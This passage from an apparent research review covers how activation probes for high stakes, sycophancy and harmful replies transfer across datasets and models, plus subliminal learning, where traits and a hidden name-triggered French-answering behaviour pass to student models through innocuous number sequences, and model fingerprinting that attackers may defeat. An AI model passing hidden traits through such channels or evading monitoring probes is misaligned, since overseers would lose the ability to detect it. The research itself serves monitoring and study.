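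The pattern is plausible, but it rests on four comparisons, and AI Liar has only 54 examples. The drop on arithmetic is almost ten points, which is too large to describe as barely a drop. The pattern could also reflect differences in difficulty between the new datasets. Training a probe on each new dataset and testing it on held-out examples from the same dataset could separate difficulty from similarity.

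Earlier studies with 70-billion-parameter models reached about 96% on both Roleplaying and the real conversations. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains most of the gap. But they also cite figures from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, where the same probe scored 88.7% on an 8-billion-parameter model and 91.6% on a 70-billion one. So size may explain only a small part of the gap, at least for high stakes.

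The best way to combine tokens also varied. For high stakes, the probes that used every token did best on the new data, scoring 74–77% compared with 69% for the last token. For sycophancy, the last token was best, because the replies follow a template and differ mainly in their final word. Using only the last token might do badly on longer replies, where the agreement could come at the start.

### How much variety the training data need

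If similarity matters, more varied training data should help. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) measured how much variety three kinds of probe need. One kind detects high-stakes situations, another detects replies that could harm a person, and the third detects replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and the tests used 6,462 conversations from 14 datasets. The main experiments used activations from Gemma-3-27B.

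Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations and fitted a curve to the AUROC for each number $n$ of conversations:

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + (n/m)^{-k}}.$$

Here $L$ is the starting level, $U$ is the level the curve approaches, and $k$ determines how steep the curve is. The half-gain size $m$ is the number of conversations needed for half of the improvement from $L$ to $U$. If $L$ is 50%, $U$ is 90% and $m$ is 22, then 22 conversations give an AUROC of 70%.

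A concept can cover several kinds of conversation. For example, an assistant can fail to follow an instruction by refusing a harmless request or by contradicting a document it was given. The table compares the three concepts using synthetic training data.

| | High stakes | Harmful replies | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of conversation | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Median half-gain size | 22 | 22 | 164 |
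| Half-gain size when training only on the kind tested | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| AUROC on other kinds after training on one kind | 98% | 86% | 80% |

Each kind of failure is about equally easy to learn to detect. Instructions need much more data mainly because learning to detect one kind helps less with the others. Checkervarty estimates that this accounts for 79% of the difference on synthetic data and 66% on real conversations.

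More conversations of the same kind don't solve this problem. When the generating models received only a general definition of following instructions, probes trained on 590 conversations had an average AUROC of 71%. With conversations generated by Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC fell from 78% at 80 conversations to 71% at 590. Telling the generating models what kinds of conversation the tests contained raised the average to 84%. Probes trained on the test distributions reached about 98%.

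These gains don't show how probes would do on completely unfamiliar traffic. The better prompts described the test datasets, and Checkervarty used other examples from the same sources to decide when to stop training. Three concepts are also too few to establish a general rule.

In Checkervarty's results, cosine similarity between signatures wouldn't have predicted which probes would transfer. Checkervarty computed a mean difference for each kind of conversation, and for all three concepts these directions were about equally close to perpendicular. Yet the probes transferred well for high stakes and much less well for instructions.

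### Different circuits for the same behaviour

A model can solve the same task differently depending on the prompt, so there may be no single signature to find, even with well-chosen data. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", where the next word should be "Mary". They varied the order of the names and used 15 wordings.

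For each prompt, they traced a circuit, the set of components that produce the answer and the signals that pass between them. To find the signals, they took an attention head that attends to a certain token and removed the parts of earlier components' output that cause this attention, one at a time, until the attention fell below a threshold. The removed parts are the signals.

In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two groups based on the order of the names, regardless of the prompt's wording. In Pythia-160M, another small model, they formed many smaller groups based on the wording. Both models therefore have several circuits for the same task, depending on the prompt.

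Often the components are the same and only the signals differ. One attention head in GPT-2 Small copies the recipient's name to the output whether that name comes first or second, but the signals it receives in the two cases have a negative cosine similarity. When the recipient comes second, the head relies on a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient comes first, the head can't use that signal and relies on more general cues about sentence structure. These descriptions are uncertain, since only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B had a description that passed a statistical test.

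Franco and colleagues found something similar when they translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese. In the multilingual model mGPT, circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. Circuit distance correlated with two measures of linguistic distance at 0.83 and 0.88, though across only six pairs of languages.

If a property shifts activations by $+u$ in one format and by $-u$ in another, the mean difference over equal numbers of both is zero. The signature then seems absent, although each format has a clear one. A direction fitted to only one format would rank examples in the other backwards, as some truth probes do with negated statements. Researchers should therefore fit a direction for each format and test it on the others before averaging across formats.

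Different circuits could still share a signature in a later layer. Both of GPT-2 Small's circuits end with the same head copying the recipient's name, so a probe on that head's output might work for both name orders even if a probe on its input fails. Franco and colleagues didn't train probes, so this is untested. It is also unclear how far the finding applies to authorship, since a model that reads a text without being asked who wrote it may not have a circuit for that question.

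### Making a signature more portable

The best-supported way to improve transfer is to vary everything about the training texts except the property, so that each format, length and source appears both with and without it. Researchers should also choose the layer, probe type and method of combining tokens by testing on whole datasets held out from training, because the choice that works best on familiar texts may only suit the template of those texts.

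Changing how the probe uses the activations can help too. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its relation to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. Probes using these descriptions had an AUROC of 75.3% when trained on competition mathematics and tested on school word problems, compared with 63.0% for standard probes. They also did better in every transfer between sets of trivia questions, by up to 13.1 points, but probes that detect unsafe content showed no gain on average (77.9% and 78.3%).

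*Prompted to Discriminate* changes the activations by asking the reader model to classify the input. This makes malicious and harmless inputs easier to separate across datasets, even when the requested labels are meaningless, so the instruction to classify seems to matter more than the criterion it names.

Checkervarty also offers a way to estimate how much varied data a probe needs. If there are $K$ kinds of text and a probe trained on one kind has an average AUROC of $T$ on the others, the mixed training set has to be larger than a set of only the kind tested by a factor of about

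$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T).$$

$R$ is 1 with perfect transfer and $K$ with no transfer ($T$ = 50%). For instructions in real conversations, $K$ is 6 and $T$ is 59%, so the estimate of $R$ is 5.1, close to the measured value of 4.7. The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of 14 datasets with real training conversations, but for only 8 of 13 with synthetic ones.

The same approach could work for authorship. Researchers could collect summaries, essays, reviews and emails by people and by a model, with several writing prompts for each, and train a separate classifier on each kind. If a classifier trained on summaries also recognises the model's emails, a few texts of each kind may be enough. Otherwise, they will need many more examples of every kind they want to detect.

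## Does a signature carry over to another model?

A direction fitted in one model usually means nothing in another. The activations may differ in size. Llama-3.1-8B's have 4,096 numbers and Gemma 3 4B's have 2,560, so one can't score a Gemma activation along a Llama direction. Even when the sizes match, a direction usually doesn't transfer, because the axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary and each training run normally starts from different random weights. Suppose that texts about sport shift model A's activations along (1, 0) and model B's along (0, 1). The two directions have a cosine of 0, even though both models represent sport equally clearly.

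Texts, unlike directions, can be passed freely between models, so one model might detect a signature that somebody planted in another model's text. Two models might also respond to the same texts so similarly that they must have a common origin. If the two models' activations are related in a regular way, a learned map could translate a direction from one model to the other.

### Reading another model's planted signature

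Ardoin and colleagues trained a network to distinguish between answers that the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B wrote under two different steering vectors. They trained a second network on news texts by the base version, then tested both networks on texts by other authors and of other types, using the same reader model as in training. The table shows text-level F1 scores.

| Author and type of the test texts | Network trained on the chat version's answers | Network trained on the base version's news texts |
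|---|---|---|
| Chat version, answers | 99% | 84% |
| Chat version, news | 84% | 94% |
| Base version, answers | 85% | 90% |
| Base version, news | 80% | 99% |
| Ministral-3-8B, answers | 51% | 65% |
| Ministral-3-8B, news | 52% | 61% |

Switching between the base and chat versions lowered scores by 5 to 14 points, about as much as switching to a new type of text (9 to 15 points). With Ministral as the author, the first network did no better than chance. The second network's scores of 61% and 65% may be no better than chance either. If they are F1 scores for only one of the two vectors, a network that always predicted that vector would get 67%.

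Ardoin and colleagues describe this as a hard boundary between architectures. But the two versions of Llama also share most of their training, since the chat version started from the base version's weights. A second Llama trained from different random weights would have the same architecture but probably different axes. Without testing such a model, we can't tell whether the shared architecture or the shared training matters.

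The test is also demanding because Ministral's activations are arranged differently from Llama's. For the labels to make sense, the researchers must have added the same two vectors to both models' activations. Raising the same 12 or so numbers favours different words in Ministral, so there is no reason to expect Llama's activations on the resulting text to contain Llama's own vector. A network trained on texts from two steered copies of Ministral might still be able to tell them apart using Llama's activations, because steering changes the wording and the experiments with unsteered text showed that one model's activations can reveal another model's style.

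### Subliminal learning

Ardoin and colleagues compare their result with subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described in *Subliminal Learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the usual experiment. Researchers give a teacher model an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and have it continue sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a student model on these numbers, which contain no reference to cats. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes replies with something like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

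In the original experiments, the preference passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, recall. Cloud and colleagues explain this by the shared starting weights. A simplified version of the argument assumes that the teacher's weights are the student's weights plus a small change $\Delta$. If $J$ is the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights, the two models' outputs differ by about $J\Delta$. One training step of size $\varepsilon$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\varepsilon J^\top J \Delta$, and

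$$\Delta^\top (\varepsilon J^\top J \Delta) = \varepsilon \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the training texts are about. If the student and teacher start from different weights, $\Delta$ is no longer small and the argument fails.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) connects the effect to steering. The researchers measured the average shift in a model's activations caused by an instruction to love an animal. Fine-tuning a student on the teacher's numbers shifted its activations in a similar direction, while the shift in students trained on ordinary numbers had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with that direction. Removing the instruction's direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect.

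They also steered teachers with random vectors, which represent no trait, and the students still learned those vectors. This is the closest parallel to the signatures of Ardoin and colleagues, because in both cases a model's text carries a trace of an arbitrary vector that a model with the same weights can pick up.

To find out whether the trace depends on the model, Blank and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. Each model read texts that the other had written with a certain preference or emotion. The researchers then steered the reader with its own vector for the same trait and measured how much this helped it to predict the text:

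$$\frac{\text{loss without steering} - \text{loss with steering}}{\text{loss without steering}}.$$

Steering helped when a model read its own text, but it made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. It also didn't help OLMo with Qwen's unfiltered replies, even though the trait is visible in their words. The test may therefore miss things that the two models share. Between two versions of OLMo-3-7B, steering helped in every case.

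#### Transfer between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning doesn't strictly require a shared base. They used small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families that differ in only some respects, such as the starting weights or the order of the training data. (They had to train some of these themselves after discovering that the published Pythia models with supposedly different starting weights all had the same ones.)

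For each pair, they compared students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student did, and those students' median gain over their matched controls.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain of these students |
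|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

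The results in every row are far above chance, even in the last row, where the two models have different architectures. But the effect is much weaker between different models, and the medians overstate it because they leave out students that didn't beat every control. For Pythia, the strongest transfer between models often required so much training that it harmed the student's language ability.

Some of the signal lies in how often each number appears. Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer within the same model in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. Any model can learn such frequencies, which may partly explain why a little of the preference reaches other models.

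Transfer was more common when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every next token rather than from the numbers the teacher generated, and it worked for 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, these include probabilities for animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, leaving out the animal names removed almost all transfer from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M.

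Two other studies suggest how much can pass between models with the same base. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on number sequences the teacher generated. The student answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a trait passed only through the scores a judge model gave the student's answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model.

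These results agree with the sharp drop that Ardoin and colleagues saw for Ministral, but they don't show how well a detector could work across models, because a student model can accumulate a faint signal over thousands of texts, while a detector may have to classify a single text.

### Do similar activations show common descent?

A company may want to know whether somebody else's model is a modified copy of its own. The signature then describes a model instead of a text, and it consists of how the model responds internally to a fixed set of inputs. Liu and colleagues distinguish such fingerprints from those based on a model's weights or its visible behaviour. They note that similarity is generally only probabilistic evidence of origin.

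A simple approach is to reuse a probe. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyDetector, which trains a classifier on the original model's activations and measures how well it works on those of a model suspected of being derived from it. This makes sense because fine-tuning usually changes the activation space only slightly. But the classifier can't handle a suspect model whose activations have a different number of dimensions. Somebody could also defeat it by reordering the dimensions and adjusting the weights to match, which wouldn't change the model's output.

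#### Centred kernel alignment

*REEF* (2024) avoids both problems by comparing which inputs each model treats as similar. Both models read the same $n$ texts, and their activations form the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. The tables $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ then contain the dot product for every pair of texts. Both tables have $n$ rows and columns, whatever the size of the activations. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

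$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(KHKH)\,\text{tr}(LHLH)}}, \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top.$$

The matrix $H$ subtracts each model's average activation. CKA is then the cosine similarity between the two tables, each written out as one long vector.

For example, suppose three texts have activations of (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0) in one model and (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0) in another. The directions differ, but the relations between the texts are the same, so CKA is 1. If the activations in a third model are (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−1, 0), the relations only partly match those in the first model, and CKA is 0.25.

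REEF treats a high score as evidence that the suspect model was derived from the original. In the usual setup, both models process 200 texts from TruthfulQA, and the activations come from the last token at layer 18. Rotating or reordering the activation space does not change the score.

#### Similar models without a common origin

Tang, Wu and colleagues object that CKA can be high for models with no common origin. Part of the problem is statistical. They generated two independent sets of 200 random vectors with 8,192 numbers each, and CKA was 0.976. In so many dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular, so both tables have large values on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else. This makes them look alike. For two random sets with $d$ numbers per vector, CKA is roughly

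$$\frac{d}{d+n},$$

which gives 8,192/8,392, or 0.976. A corrected version of CKA that ignores the diagonals reduced the score to 0.001.

Correcting the formula solves only part of the problem. Seven models from different developers or training runs, including Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen models, still had corrected scores of 0.61–0.80 with each other. When the researchers replaced all the weights with random ones, the average score fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Training must therefore make models more alike, probably because they learn from similar text.

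Inferring a model's parent from this similarity can even give the wrong answer. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B had a corrected similarity score of 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, but 0.674 with its own chat version.

In a larger comparison, Tang, Wu and colleagues used 14 original models and 56 candidates, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. They classified a pair as related if it scored at least 0.5. TrFP is their proposed alternative, and PCS and ICS compare weights. PCS doesn't work on one kind of compressed model, so its results cover fewer pairs.

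| Method | Related pairs accepted | Unrelated pairs rejected | Average score, related | Average score, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | 100% | 0% | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| TrFP | 100% | 100% | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| ICS | 93.9% | 100% | 0.93 | 0.003 |
| PCS | 91.7% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.03 |

Much of REEF's failure to reject any unrelated pair comes from its threshold. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran REEF on 34 models and used it to rank the possible parents of 22 suspects. The right parent came first for 15 suspects and in the top three for 21, even though the candidates included other models from the same family. CKA scores therefore contain information about descent, but a score above 0.5 doesn't prove that one model descends from another.

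#### Comparing the path through the layers

TrFP measures how much each layer changes an activation. If $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$ at the last token of a text, it computes

$$\rho_\ell = \frac{\lVert h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell \rVert}{\lVert h_\ell \rVert}, \qquad \delta_\ell = \rho_\ell - \rho_{\ell-1}, \qquad e_\ell = \lVert h_{\ell+1} - h_0 \rVert.$$

TrFP computes three values at each layer: the relative size of the change in the vector, the difference from the previous layer's change, and the total distance from the starting vector. All three depend only on lengths, so the orientation of the space doesn't affect them. TrFP then subtracts each layer's average over 200 texts, because otherwise the features common to all texts would dominate. It takes the cosine similarity between the two models' values for each text and averages it over texts and layers.

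This fingerprint is also hard to remove by further training. CodeLlama-7B is Llama-2-7B trained on another 500 billion tokens, and its TrFP similarity to the original was 0.999, while its ICS similarity was 0.02. Attackers who knew the method could push the TrFP similarity close to −1 on their own test texts, but it stayed above 0.5 on the owner's secret texts. The protection therefore depends on keeping those texts secret.

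The perfect result in the table covers only seven groups of models. A harder test would use models with the same architecture and training data but different starting weights, like those of Tang, Anand and Paulo. Such models might take similar paths through their layers even if neither is a copy of the other. Tang, Wu and colleagues also say they still have to test TrFP on a wider range of architectures.

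### Translating a direction with a learned map

The similarity between unrelated models is a problem for tracing their origin, but it makes translation easier. If two models arrange texts in much the same way, a fairly simple function should turn one model's activations into the other's. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses an affine map,

$$h_B \approx M_{A \to B}\, h_A + b_{A \to B}.$$

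Both models process the same neutral texts, and ridge regression finds the matrix and offset that best predict B's activations from A's, with a penalty on large matrix entries. The texts don't need labels, but there are many numbers to estimate. The matrix for a map from Gemma 3 4B to Llama-3.1-8B would have about 10.5 million entries.

#### Different rules for steering vectors and probes

A steering vector is a change in the activation, so it becomes $M_{A \to B}\, v$ in model B. A probe needs a different rule, because it turns an activation into a score. To use A's probe $w$ on B, one first translates B's activation back into A's space:

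$$w^\top (M_{B \to A}\, h_B + b_{B \to A}) = (M_{B \to A}^\top w)^\top h_B + \text{constant}.$$

The translated probe is therefore $M_{B \to A}^\top w$. The study fits the map from B to A separately because a map between spaces of different sizes has no inverse.

Steering vectors and probes convert differently even in two dimensions. Suppose B's activations are the same as A's except that the second number is twice as large. The steering vector (1, 1) then becomes (1, 2). A probe that adds A's two numbers has to halve B's second number, so its weights become (1, 0.5). Using the steering rule for the probe would give the second number four times the correct weight.

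If B's space is only a rotated version of A's, the two rules give the same result. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation, based on the vectors that the Jacobian lens assigns to words. The study fits the best rotation on one set of concepts and tests it by steering with others. For comparison, it also steers with the receiving model's own vectors, with random directions, and with a rotation fitted to wrongly matched pairs. The last comparison tests whether the correct pairing of concepts matters.

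#### Successes and failures

Translation has worked mostly between related models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted a map between models using only the vectors they use to score possible next tokens. The two models' vectors for the same token form a pair, so fitting the map requires no texts. Once translated, steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters had similar effects on the 8-billion-parameter version in most cases. The method depends on the two models' token vectors being arranged similarly.

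*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred probes for eight classification tasks from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M. It also transferred steering vectors, which make the model answer in a particular language, from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. The transferred vector worked about as well as the larger model's own vector for some languages and barely worked for others, with few cases in between. An average over languages would hide this split, so researchers need to test each transferred direction separately.

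How well a signature carries over also depends on what is mapped between the models. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used vectors from a smaller model to steer a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. Steering worked better after mapping sparse-autoencoder coefficients to the larger model than after mapping the smaller model's activations directly.

Even a translated probe that works may not be worth using. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, jailbreak probes transferred from another model did worse than simple word counts.

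If both models are available, an investigator can also translate activations between them instead of translating the vector. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) uses this approach. To steer model A with model B's vector, the software maps A's activation into B's space, applies the vector there and maps the resulting change back. The maps can combine several layers, so they don't require each layer of A to correspond to one layer of B.

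Analysing a finished text rarely requires translating a signature from one model to another. An investigator who has a Llama probe can run the text through Llama, whoever wrote it. With labelled texts, the investigator can also fit a new probe in another reader model, as Vishnyakov and Gaintseva did for SV-Detect. A map between models is more useful for steering a second model or for monitoring what happens inside it, such as whether it is likely to answer a question correctly.

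A map could also allow a fairer test of planted signatures. Researchers could translate Llama's steering vector before adding it to Ministral, rather than adding the same numbers unchanged, and then have Llama read the text Ministral writes. If Llama's activations leaned towards the original vector, the boundary that Ardoin and colleagues found would be partly due to the models' different coordinates. The test might still fail, because researchers fit these maps on ordinary text, which may not be enough to learn how a random direction in one model corresponds to a direction in another. Nobody seems to have tried this yet.
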